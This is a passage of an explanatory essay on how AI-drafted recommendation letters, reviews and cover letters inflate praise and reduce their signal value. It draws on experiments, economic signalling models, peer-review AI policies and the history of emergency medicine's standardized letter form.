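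These writers had put their own opinions into words before they saw the AI draft, so they could compare the two. They still preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and roughly half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. A manager who decides on a verdict before opening a chatbot is in the same position, and these results suggest that deciding first may not be enough to keep the tone accurate.

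In a second experiment with 669 writers, some saw warnings that AI tends to alter their writing, for example by making their political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not make them more likely to edit the draft or less likely to prefer it.

When the model started from a person's full paragraph, readers' impressions of the writer changed about half as much as when it started from bullet points or a number. A referee who writes a complete letter and asks the model to polish it should therefore end up with a less distorted letter than one who supplies a few notes. But readers' impressions still changed somewhat, even though the model only had to rewrite or improve an existing text.

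The participants had little at stake in their political paragraphs, whereas a referee's reputation depends on what they sign, so a referee might edit more carefully. But the participants were describing their own views, and some of the changes went against what they said they wanted. A referee may not object to a student being described too warmly. The AI versions made writers' opinions seem more extreme as well as friendlier. If the same happens in evaluations of people, a mildly positive referee could sound enthusiastic, but a mildly critical one could sound harsh.

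Expertise may make people edit AI drafts more. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers revised abstracts of scientific papers. Participants changed AI-written abstracts by about 63 characters less than human-written ones, but those with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones. The study attributes most of the overall difference to qualities of the text, such as readability, rather than to participants' beliefs about AI. This is worrying for evaluations because an inflated letter can read well, and someone who stops editing once the prose is good may never check whether the praise is true.

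### Drafts that change the signer's mind

Reading and editing an overgenerous draft may change the signer's opinion, so that they sincerely agree with it when they approve it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this with 1,506 people who wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

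*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from two later experiments with 2,582 people, whose own attitudes shifted after they wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already have firm views. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realize this is happening to them.

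If the same thing happens with evaluations, asking signers whether they agree with the draft would miss some of the inflation. A manager who thought an employee had an average year might read a fluent draft praising the employee, come to think the year was rather good, and sign honestly. Only a record of what the manager thought before reading the draft would reveal the change.

No published experiment seems to have tested this with a manager's opinion of an employee or a referee's opinion of a student. The nearest evidence is from restaurant reviews. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* that people wrote more positive reviews when the phrases suggested as they typed were skewed towards praise. The suggestions may have changed what people thought of the restaurant, or may only have made praise quicker to type. A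 referee who has supervised a student for three years should be harder to persuade than someone remembering a meal, but may be just as tempted to use praise that is quicker to type.

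## What inflated praise does to the information readers receive

People who sign AI drafts often leave most of the wording unchanged, so some of the model's extra praise probably reaches readers. How much harm it does depends on whether readers can correct for it, and the argument's third premise is that they cannot.

The useful measure of the harm from inflated praise is how much signal value evaluations lose. An evaluation's signal value is how much reading it should change a reader's estimate of the person being evaluated. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013), a study of American grades since 1972, similarly argues that grade inflation must be understood in terms of how well grades signal achievement.

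### Costly signals and cheap talk

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can learn from a document even when every applicant has a reason to exaggerate. A qualification that teaches nothing useful can still separate good applicants from weak ones if good applicants find it easier to earn. Suppose a job that requires the qualification pays an extra 10, and the time and effort of earning it are equivalent to losing 6 for a good applicant and 14 for a weak one. Only good applicants will earn it, so employers can trust it. If a new technology reduces both figures to 1, everybody gets the qualification and it no longer distinguishes anyone.

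Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender bears no expense or penalty for sending it, whatever it says. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and the reader want similar things. In a version of their standard example adapted to recommendation letters, students' merit is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the reader wants to estimate it accurately, and the referee wants every student rated 10 points too high. The reader knows this, so precise claims aren't credible. Even the most informative letters possible then only separate the bottom 30% of students from the other 70%, who all get the same warm letter. The referee only wanted to raise the ratings, but ends up compressing them too. If the referee wants to add 25 points or more, the letters contain no information about merit.

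Recommendation letters have taken referees some effort to write, and it is easier to fill a page about a student who did memorable work than about one the referee can barely remember. A model makes both pages equally quick to write. Time also limited how many students a referee would agree to recommend. A professor who can produce a letter in five minutes has less reason to turn anyone down, so the existence of a letter may mean less than it did.

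Referees who use AI can still lose the trust of employers they write to every year. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, quote Robert Gordon, who directed the placement of Northwestern University's graduating economists. When recruiters asked for the three best people, Gordon offered the names of the six best. Naming six helped more students than naming three would have, but recruiters would soon have stopped calling if he had named everyone. A schoolteacher whose students apply to dozens of distant colleges has much less of a reputation to protect.

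### A simple model of a letter

Suppose a letter's favourability, s, depends on the candidate's quality, q:

s = a + bq + noise

The number a is the general level of generosity, and b is how strongly favourability responds to quality. The noise is everything else, such as the referee's mood and writing skill. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, the share of the variation in favourability that comes from quality is b²/(b² + 1). This share is the square of the correlation between favourability and quality.

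| Letters | Share due to quality | Chance that the better of two candidates has the more favourable letter |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.50 | 75% |
| b = 1, every letter one point higher | 0.50 | 75% |
| b = 1, a random half one point higher | 0.44 | 73% |
| b = 0.5 | 0.20 | 65% |
| b = 0.1 | 0.01 | 53% |

Adding a point to every letter raises a, but a reader who knows about it loses no information. If AI adds a point to a random half of the letters and readers can't tell which half, the extra variance is 0.25 and the share falls modestly, to 1/2.25, or about 0.44. Halving b loses much more information, and at b = 0.1 a reader learns almost nothing from the letters. Knowing the signer's habits doesn't recover what was lost, just as it didn't for the five candidates whose ratings were all 4s and 5s.

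In practice, the extra point is unlikely to go to a random half. The squared correlation falls to about 0.25 if the point goes to everyone of below-average quality, and rises to about 0.64 if it goes to everyone above average. The number of inflated letters and the size of the inflation are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from who gets the extra point.

Compression does no harm if the noise shrinks by the same proportion. When b falls from 1 to 0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise also halves, readers can rescale the differences without losing information. Half of the noise variance might come from some referees being more generous than others. If having a single model draft all the letters removed that half, the letters would be at least as informative as before as long as b stayed above about 0.71. But when ChatGPT wrote letters from West Virginia applicants' own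 materials, the gap between the stronger and weaker groups' letters disappeared, which suggests that b was close to zero.

### Inflation that fools nobody

Inflation can continue even after readers recognize it. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) explains why. In its model, a school wants good jobs for its students, especially its best students. Employers can see how many As the school gives, but they don't know whether it has unusually good students this year or is just being generous.

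Suppose 60 of a school's 100 students deserve an A in a strong year and 40 in a weak one, and both kinds of year are equally common. Suppose also that a good student's pay matters four times as much to the school as a mediocre student's. Chan and colleagues' formula implies that the school will give 60 As in half of its weak years. Employers who see 60 As work out that, on average, 89% of those students deserve them, and they pay accordingly.

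The employers are right on average, and the school gains nothing by inflating grades. In weak years it does exactly as well as it would by grading honestly, and in strong years its best students earn less than they should. The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but it can't.

The inflation can also spread. If student quality tends to rise and fall together across schools, generous grades at one school make it more believable that another has had a good year too. Similarly, a professor who usually writes two glowing letters a year and now writes five may have had an exceptional class or may have started using a chatbot to draft them.

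Ostrovsky and Schwarz show that a school can gain by hiding differences between its students even when employers know it is doing so. In one example, students' abilities range evenly from 0 to 100 at half of all schools, and from 0 to 50 at the others. Jobs range evenly in desirability from 0 to 100, and the best jobs go to the students with the highest expected ability. If every school reports abilities accurately, students at the better schools get jobs with an average desirability of 62.5. If one of these schools reveals no grades, employers treat each of its students as having the school's average ability of 50. Because the other schools have so many weak students, 50 is higher than the ability of three-quarters of all students, so everyone at the school gets a job with a desirability of 75.

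Those jobs come at the expense of students at other schools and of the school's own best students, who could have had jobs worth nearly 100. In two other examples, without the oversupply of weak students, schools had nothing to gain from hiding differences between students. But Ostrovsky and Schwarz found that nearly 40% of American high schools did not disclose class rank to colleges, and that most top business schools had a norm of not revealing grades to employers.

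A referee with several students looking for jobs can have the same incentive. Writing five equally impressive letters used to take some work, but a referee can now have a model draft them from only a little information about each student.

An article on VoxEU argues that strategic grading can leave employers better off than perfectly accurate grades would, because it gives schools a reason to invest in education and students a reason to work harder. This argument depends on schools improving the students they grade, and a chatbot that makes letters kinder seems unlikely to encourage anyone to teach better.

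### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

No field study seems to have measured how readers of recommendation letters or performance reviews changed their decisions once AI drafting became common. The closest evidence is about cover letters, in which applicants describe themselves.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short projects. A language model scored each written proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how well the worker had tailored it to the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote better ones and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took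 only a minute and a half, so even a small effort was informative.

In the 2024 data, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth only $15 to employers. Scores no longer predicted whether the worker would earn five stars, although time spent on the application still did. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores. Employers had never seen how long workers spent on applications, and now they could no longer infer it from the proposals.

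The standard deviation of the proposals' scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6 even as the scores became less informative. In terms of the simple model, the scores responded less to quality and contained more noise. A personnel department that checks only whether this year's reviews still differ from one another could therefore miss a serious loss of information.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals are completely uninformative. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is partly because employers would rely more on price, and more able workers tend to have higher costs. Employers would hire workers with both the highest ability and the highest costs 24% less often. Workers' track records would help little, because country, reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about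 3% of the variation in ability.

These figures describe an extreme case in which the proposals have no value, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The simulation also leaves out other effects of AI, such as making weak programmers more productive.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some subscribers a button that generates a cover letter. Using the button made letters match the job description 1.3 standard deviations more closely, and workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most. Most users submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job description and whether the worker got a callback fell by 52%.

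The correlation also fell for letters written without the button. Employers couldn't tell which workers had used it, so they had reason to discount every well-matched letter, including those written with care. They relied more on workers' records, and the correlation between callbacks and the website's reputation score rose by 22%. Employers who had recently hired for similar work adjusted more than inexperienced ones.

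Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages. But employers could have hired the same number of people and chosen worse ones, so the loss of information may still have done harm. Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts only a 1.5% drop in hiring, despite a large change in who gets hired. Cui and colleagues' study covers only the first five months after the launch, and they call the result preliminary.

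### Experiments with recruiters and investors

The simple model implies that AI can make readers more or less accurate, depending on whom it helps. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which also reports a test they ran in 2023. They had 343 people write pitches to employers or investors, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person wrote without ChatGPT and then revised with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience estimated how likely each writer was to be a real expert. These evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

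Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher for quality, but their average estimate of the chance that the writer was an expert stayed at 45%. They had corrected for the general improvement, as the model predicts, but they couldn't correct for ChatGPT having helped non-experts slightly more than experts. By the researchers' main measures, evaluators' errors and uncertainty rose by 4 to 9%, and evaluators were willing to pay about 6% more for a background check or market research. The effect is small, and a plain average of the squared errors hardly changed.

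Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that expertise helped these writers use ChatGPT well despite weaker English. Similarly, a referee who knows a student well but writes awkward English might produce a more informative letter with a model's help.

In Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues' *Labor Market Signals*, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters from the companies, who did not know this, rated that group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weakest applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview applicants from that group.

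The recruiters cared most about clarity and about why the applicant wanted the job. ChatGPT mostly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion. It reduced grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer. Students repeatedly asked it to improve their paragraphs on motivation, without much success. Readers who look for something specific may therefore be less impressed by polish than their overall ratings suggest. But ChatGPT 3.5 was already dated in 2024, and a 2026 model could probably write a much more convincing paragraph about why an applicant wants to work for a bank.

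### How a referee differs from an applicant

AI drafting may make cover letters and recommendation letters less informative for different reasons. On Freelancer.com, a cover letter was useful largely because it showed that the worker had made the effort to read the job description. A recommendation letter is also testimony from someone who has watched the candidate work. If the referee puts that knowledge into the prompt, readers should lose less information than they did on Freelancer.com. If the prompt contains only a CV, the letter adds little to the candidate's own cover letter.

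Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. When AI makes writing easier, persuasive writing becomes a weaker signal because everyone can produce it, but readers can get better information because it takes less effort to provide. Applicants in a crowded job market nearly always write to persuade. Referees do some of both, and an employee's annual review is meant mainly to inform. A manager with no bonus or friendship at stake might therefore use AI to write a more detailed and useful review.

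Recommendation letters could also lose more information than Freelancer.com proposals. MrHonner, the teacher who spent about 100 hours on some 30 letters, averaged more than three hours per letter, whereas the average proposal took 90 seconds. A college that received one of his letters could tell that a teacher had thought the student worth several hours of work. Employers on Freelancer.com could also check a reputation score based on past work, which most 17-year-olds don't have.

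### Readers who don't suspect AI

Readers can correct for AI only if they suspect someone used it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults in late 2024 to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants heard different accounts of who wrote them.

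| What participants heard about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Alex or AI may have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

The scale combines ratings of ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and its overall average is near zero. People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed Alex had written every word. Even a direct reminder that the email might be AI-generated had a limited effect. Comparing the averages suggests that these readers put the chance of AI authorship at about 19% overall, 14% for the cover letter and 20% for the feedback. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

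A reader who trusts inflated letters can judge quality less accurately than one who ignores letters altogether. Suppose AI adds a point to every letter and also halves b, from 1 to 0.5. The average squared error in a reader's estimate of quality then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if the reader knows about the change, and to about 1.06 if the reader goes on interpreting letters in the old way. Ignoring letters would give an error of 1.

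Professional readers are probably warier than Zhu and Molnar's participants, who were judging Alex rather than a third person. Admissions officers in late 2026 have also had two more years to get used to AI. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within months without having to identify individual AI letters, which people are bad at. The 401 recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' second experiment did no better than chance, and the doctors who read promotion letters did only slightly better, so a suspicious reader can discount all warm letters but can't tell which ones to discount most.

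A reader may also be an AI model. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. The letters' tone was almost as positive as the researchers' measure allows, whichever model wrote them, but the AI readers still scored some models' letters higher than others'. In the worst combination of models, about two of every 25 well-matched candidates ranked below weaker ones only because a different model had written their letters.

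This shift is also uneven, because a candidate usually can't know which model the employer uses. It matters less when the reader has other evidence. When the AI readers also saw the candidate's CV, the most favoured model's average advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points out of 10.

### Whether letters predicted much anyway

Research on selection gives some support to the view that letters were always nearly useless, in which case inflation had little information to destroy. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between reference checks and later job performance at 0.26, compared with 0.51 for tests of general mental ability. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, which in the simple model would put b at roughly 0.27. For university admissions, Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014) combined earlier studies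 and found that recommendation letters predicted performance only weakly. The letters did add some information about which students would finish their degrees, which grades and test scores predict poorly.

Readers of pitches were no more accurate. Across pitches written with and without ChatGPT, evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' study gave 36% of the experts and 32% of the non-experts better than 60% odds of being experts. Their average squared error was higher than if they had always answered "50%". This suggests that their accuracy was already too low for AI to reduce it much.

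But a few letters can be very useful even when the overall correlation is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates would be disastrous. Referees write the same warm letter about nearly everyone, but they clearly warn about 10 of those 50 and, mistakenly, about 10 of the other 950. The correlation between warnings and disasters is only about 0.3, close to the figure for reference checks. But a candidate with a warning has a 50% chance of being a disaster, against about 4% for a candidate without one. A committee would therefore have good reason to heed the 20 warnings, even though the other 980 letters are useless.

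Specific details could work the same way. A committee may learn nothing from "outstanding" but a lot from reading that a student found a mistake in the professor's published data. The recruiters studied by Abbas Nejad and colleagues also seemed to care about a few particular things and discount the rest.

It is not clear that real letters work like this. An average correlation can't show whether a few letters supplied most of the information. Still, only 6% of the references that Siskind reviewed in 1966 contained specific criticism, so any information from warnings must have come from a small minority of letters. If those few letters supplied most of the information, the average warmth of AI letters matters less than whether AI drafts keep the warnings. A model that works from a CV has no warning to pass on, and one that works from a referee's notes might soften "needs close supervision"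 into "thrives with mentorship", so the reader would lose the most useful sentence in the letter. AI could also invent details, which would make the true ones less believable.

### Who gains and who loses

Compression helps weak candidates and hurts strong ones. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the workers who lose most are able people whom employers would choose only if their ability were visible. Unlike those workers, candidates for a residency or a doctoral place don't compete on price, but some have an equivalent disadvantage, such as a degree from an unknown university. A convincing letter used to be one of their few ways to overcome it.

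Newcomers lose when readers turn to track records, as employers on Freelancer.com did. If readers instead call people they trust, as Rosovsky and Hartley expected, candidates with well-connected referees gain an advantage. Candidates whose referees still write every word themselves may also lose, because readers who can't tell those letters from the others will discount them too.

Some people deserve to gain, such as good students whose referees write badly or would have recycled an old letter.

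In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the readers were employers, and they were almost unharmed. They hired less able workers, but a 5% fall in wages made up for it. Workers as a group lost about 4% of their benefit from the market. A hospital or university pays a resident or a funded doctoral student the same stipend however good they are, so when it turns down a better candidate for a weaker one, lower pay doesn't offset the loss.

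## What institutions can do about it

Hospitals and universities therefore have good reason to keep the letters they receive informative. They could restrict AI drafting, ask signers to disclose it, change when in the writing process the model is used, or collect evidence that a model can't easily inflate. Most of the research on these remedies comes from peer review and American medical residencies, where organizers can change a rule for thousands of evaluations at once.

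### Bans and limits

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading conferences and journals.

| Reviewers' use of AI | 63 AI conferences | 48 medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Allowed for some purposes | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Medical journals probably adopted these rules more to protect confidentiality than to prevent inflated praise. Of the 18 that allow some AI use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. That may limit inflation anyway, since a model without the manuscript has little basis for its own verdict.

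A ban on AI drafting, if everyone obeyed it, would remove any level inflation, compression and embellishment that models add, but not the inflation that people produce unaided. The gain may also be small, since scores at ICML 2026 were almost identical whether the organizers banned AI or allowed limited use.

ICML adopted two policies because its members disagreed about what reviewers should be allowed to do. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on reviewers who used no AI only if they were willing to review under the same ban. This is fair to both sides, but it depends on reviewers keeping their word. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken the rules.

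A rule that allows AI only for polishing is especially hard to enforce. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, expand their main points, or write reviews of the same papers from scratch. Pangram's detector labelled 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews as AI and none of the human ones, though it may have seen some of those public reviews in training. But it labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors often flag human text after very light polishing.

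A 3% error rate matters more when fewer people are cheating. Suppose that, of 1,000 reviewers, 500 use a model only to polish their reviews and 20 have it write everything. At Pangram's rates, the organizers would catch all or nearly all of the 20 and wrongly accuse about 16 of the others, so almost half of the accusations would be false. If 200 reviewers had a model write everything, about 7% of the accusations would be false.

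Saha and colleagues suspect that Emi's estimate for ICLR 2026, that 21% of reviews were fully AI-written, includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. Polishing alone can't explain much of it. Even if every reviewer had polished their review with AI, mistaking 3.1% of polished reviews for fully AI-written ones would account for only about 3 of the 21 percentage points. A larger share may come from reviewers who wrote down their main objections and had a model expand them. Those reviews could look fully AI-written but still contain a human judgement, which matters most for inflation.

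Bans on AI drafting are even harder to enforce for recommendation letters than for peer reviews. A conference can punish a reviewer by rejecting the reviewer's own papers, but an admissions committee usually has no power over a letter writer. If the committee throws out a letter that looks AI-written, it punishes the applicant, who may never have seen the letter.

### Disclosure

ICLR required reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model, and held them responsible for what it produced. The best argument for disclosure is that it helps readers correct for uneven inflation. If readers knew which letters AI had inflated by exactly one point, they could subtract the point and lose no information. But if AI has given people of different ability the same praise, disclosure can't restore the differences between them.

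People who disclose their use of AI tend to suffer for it. Zhu and Molnar's participants thought much less of Alex when told that AI had written the email, and hardly suspected AI when told nothing. A referee who expects the same reaction has a reason to keep quiet, especially when disclosure would hurt the student. If only scrupulous referees disclose, readers will unfairly discount their letters while trusting those of referees who kept quiet.

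"I used AI" is also too vague, because it could describe a spelling check or a letter written entirely from a CV. A referee could instead say who chose the rating and what information the model had. This might lose less goodwill, since the Hungarian employees reacted about as well to feedback that a manager wrote and AI refined as to feedback written without AI. But readers would have to trust the referee's account.

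Institutions could strengthen disclosure by having referees attach the notes they gave the model. Readers could then compare the letter with the notes to spot embellishment, or might find the notes sufficient on their own, but they couldn't tell whether the notes themselves were too generous.

### Recording a verdict first

Fichtl and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess a paper independently before looking at any AI feedback. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one sees, and preserve differences between reviewers. Managers and referees could follow the same rule by recording a rating and their reasons before opening a chatbot. This would protect their ratings from model scores that are too high and too close together.

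Having evaluators record a rating before the AI drafts the evaluation may not keep the text from being inflated. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people wrote down their own opinions first and still accepted AI paragraphs that made them sound friendlier and more confident. Institutions should therefore send the original rating along with the finished text, so that whoever decides on promotions can compare the two.

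Saha and colleagues found that a model asked to polish a review often added new content if the reviewer also uploaded the paper or forgot to say that the content should stay the same. A signer who wants only better prose should give the model the finished text without background documents, then check that the model has added nothing.

Evaluators can get around this rule by asking a chatbot for its opinion before recording their own. Recording a verdict first also doesn't correct a manager's own leniency. The managers at OPM who gave out 4s and 5s to secure bonuses would have given the same ratings under this rule.

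An employer could test whether the rule helps by randomly choosing which managers must record a rating before using the drafting tool, then comparing the two groups' final ratings with an independent measure of the employees' work. The recorded ratings would also show how often managers changed a rating after seeing a draft, and whether they raised or lowered it.

### AI as a critic

A model can also comment on an evaluation that a person has already written. ICLR tested this on a very large scale in late 2024, while papers for its 2025 conference were under review (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). The organizers randomly chose whether none, half or all of a paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent private suggestions, which the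 reviewer was free to ignore.

Two copies of the model searched each review for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. A third merged their suggestions, a fourth removed any that were wrong or petty, and a fifth put them in a standard format. Automated tests then checked the result. The process cost about 50 cents per review.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but all 100 came from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions.

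The feedback had no significant effect on the average change in scores. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review eligible for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the effect on the acceptance rate between a fall of 0.3 percentage points and a rise of 3.3. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar see the result as consistent with their aim of improving the discussion without arguing for or against a paper.

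The trial is good evidence that a model can help with reviews without raising scores much. It is weaker evidence that a critic can reduce inflation, because the system wasn't designed for that and mostly prompted reviewers to make their criticisms more specific. A reviewer who wrote "the experiments are unconvincing" might have to explain why, while one who wrote "the experiments are excellent" would probably get no feedback. In principle, this could even encourage praise by making criticism more work.

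A critic aimed at inflation would challenge the praise as well. It could ask a referee for an example of the "exceptional judgement" described in a letter, or point out that an award mentioned in the letter isn't in the referee's notes. This would address embellishment most directly. To help with compression, the critic would need several evaluations written by the same person, so that it could ask a manager why all nine members of a team had "exceeded expectations". The ICLR system wasn't given the reviewer's scores, so it couldn't flag a high score attached to a list of fatal flaws.

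The main weakness of optional feedback is that people can ignore it, as most ICLR reviewers did. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, so the feedback may have influenced careful reviewers more than careless ones. Managers who must give an example for every compliment can also get around that requirement by asking another chatbot to invent one.

### Thirty years of a standard form

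Emergency medicine in the United States has the longest experience with a form that asks for a rank among peers. In 1995, the Council of Residency Directors in Emergency Medicine set up a task force to replace long, inconsistent letters with something shorter that better distinguished between applicants. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes how the form developed. Committees could interpret it faster than a narrative letter, and different readers agreed more about what it meant.

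But writers soon inflated the ranks. *Characterization of the Council of Emergency Medicine Residency Directors' standardized letter* (Love, Deiorio and colleagues, 2013) examined 602 of the forms from 2011–12. Writers who answered the question about overall standing put 40.1% of students in the top 10%, and 83.2% above their peers. Writers altered the form in 12.6% of cases, and about two-thirds left at least one question blank.

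In 2012 the council renamed the form from "letter of recommendation" to "letter of evaluation", replaced some adjectives with comparisons to peers, and limited the comments to 250 words. In 2016 it moved the form online so that writers could no longer alter it. Jackson, Bond and colleagues (2019) found in *Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation (SLOE)* that the ranks were better spread in the first year of the online form than in 2011–12. A 2022 revision added questions about whether a student could be trusted with particular clinical tasks.

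*eSLOE 2.0*, by Bord, Karl and colleagues, analysed 11,789 letters from the first two years of the 2022 version. The table compares its figures with the earlier ones and with those for the letters from doctors outside the specialty that Gowman and colleagues studied. The last column, calculated from the published shares, gives the chance that two randomly chosen candidates would receive different ranks of the four available (top 10%, rest of the top third, middle third and lower third).

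| Letters | Top 10% | Rest of top third | Lower two-thirds | Chance of different ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ranking of a typical group | 10% | 23% | 67% | 71% |
| Emergency doctors, 2011–12 | 40% | 43% | 17% | about 63% |
| Doctors outside the specialty, 2020–21 | 62% | 33% | 5% | about 51% |
| Emergency doctors, 2022–24 | 21% | 37% | 42% | 71% |

If the candidates were typical, the 2022–24 letters are still inflated, because they place twice as many candidates in the top 10% as they should and only 10.0% in the lower third. But they give two candidates different ranks as often as an accurate ranking would, so the inflation has not bunched candidates into too few ranks. The comparison with 2011–12 is rough, because the earlier question asked writers to compare the student with peers, and the later one asked them to compare the student with the applicants on their own list. Different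 ranks are useful only if the better candidate gets the higher one. Some encouraging evidence comes from national data presented in 2025, which Hegarty and colleagues say linked the letters to performance in residency and to whether residents finished it.

Some institutions still inflate ratings more than others. *Hawks and doves in standardized letters of evaluation* (Shappell, Hegarty and colleagues, 2024) covers 20,407 letters from institutions that wrote at least ten a year. Only 35 to 50% of institutions gave neutral ratings, depending on the year, and most of the others were generous. Fewer than half of the institutions followed the official guidelines closely. A reader can partly correct for this if the form shows how often the same institution has used each rank before. This is harder to do for letters from people who write few of them, and those people also tend to give higher ratings.

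Referees have an understandable reason to avoid the lowest rank. Hansroth, Davis and colleagues (2020) found that applicants with at least one lower-third ranking had 79% lower odds of getting a place in emergency medicine. Lowering the odds by that much would reduce a 90% chance to about 65%. Some of the difference must reflect weaker applicants rather than the ranking itself, but a referee who likes a student won't want to take the risk.

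The council has since tried to make generous ratings take slightly more effort. For 2024–25, it preset the ratings for communication and professionalism to 3 out of 5 and added a pop-up asking writers to justify any 1 or 5. Pelletier-Bui, Franzen and colleagues (2025), in *CORD Abstracts Issue 2025*, report that the share of students rated 5 fell by between 12.3 and 19.7 percentage points, depending on the quality rated. There was no control group, but a fall that large in one year is unlikely to be a coincidence.

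Lower ratings are not necessarily more informative. A referee who leaves every rating at 3 to save time avoids inflation but no longer distinguishes between the people being rated. Requiring a justification may also be less of a deterrent now that a model can write one in seconds.

*The SLOE 2.0 becomes the subjective letter of evaluation* (Golden, Li and Stull, 2023) objects that the 2022 form relies on subjective judgements that depend on the programme as well as the student. This disadvantages students who train under strict or inexperienced referees. Narrative letters have the same problem, but it is harder to see in them.

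Adding a numerical scale doesn't guarantee any of these improvements. Orthopaedic surgery adopted a form with percentile ratings, which in principle leaves room to distinguish candidates. But *When (Almost) Everyone is Above Average* (Inclan, Cooperstein and colleagues, 2020) found average ratings between the 86th and 92nd percentiles in all nine categories. Writers marked 48% of applicants as "ranked to guarantee match", the strongest endorsement.

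When AI drafts recommendation letters, the main advantage of a form that asks for both a rank and comments is that the referee can choose the rank personally and leave only the comments to a model. Warm comments then do less harm because readers can check them against the rank, as they can check comments against a score in peer review. If the referee asks the model to choose the rank too, the form offers no protection against inflated praise.

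### Prompts that demand weaknesses

Changing the prompt is easier than changing the form. A university could give referees an AI prompt that asks for the candidate's main weakness, or for a comparison with other students the referee has taught. Asking for a weakness should make the letter less uniformly positive, while a comparison is more likely to help readers tell strong candidates from average ones.

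For model-written reviews and ratings, the evidence is stronger for giving the model other work to compare against than for telling it to be harsh. Zhu and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to be a harsh reviewer lowered its scores but pushed them closer together, while giving it reference papers spread them out. The same model rated job applications more accurately when it rated them in groups. None of these experiments used recommendation letters, and referees often can't show the model other students' full records.

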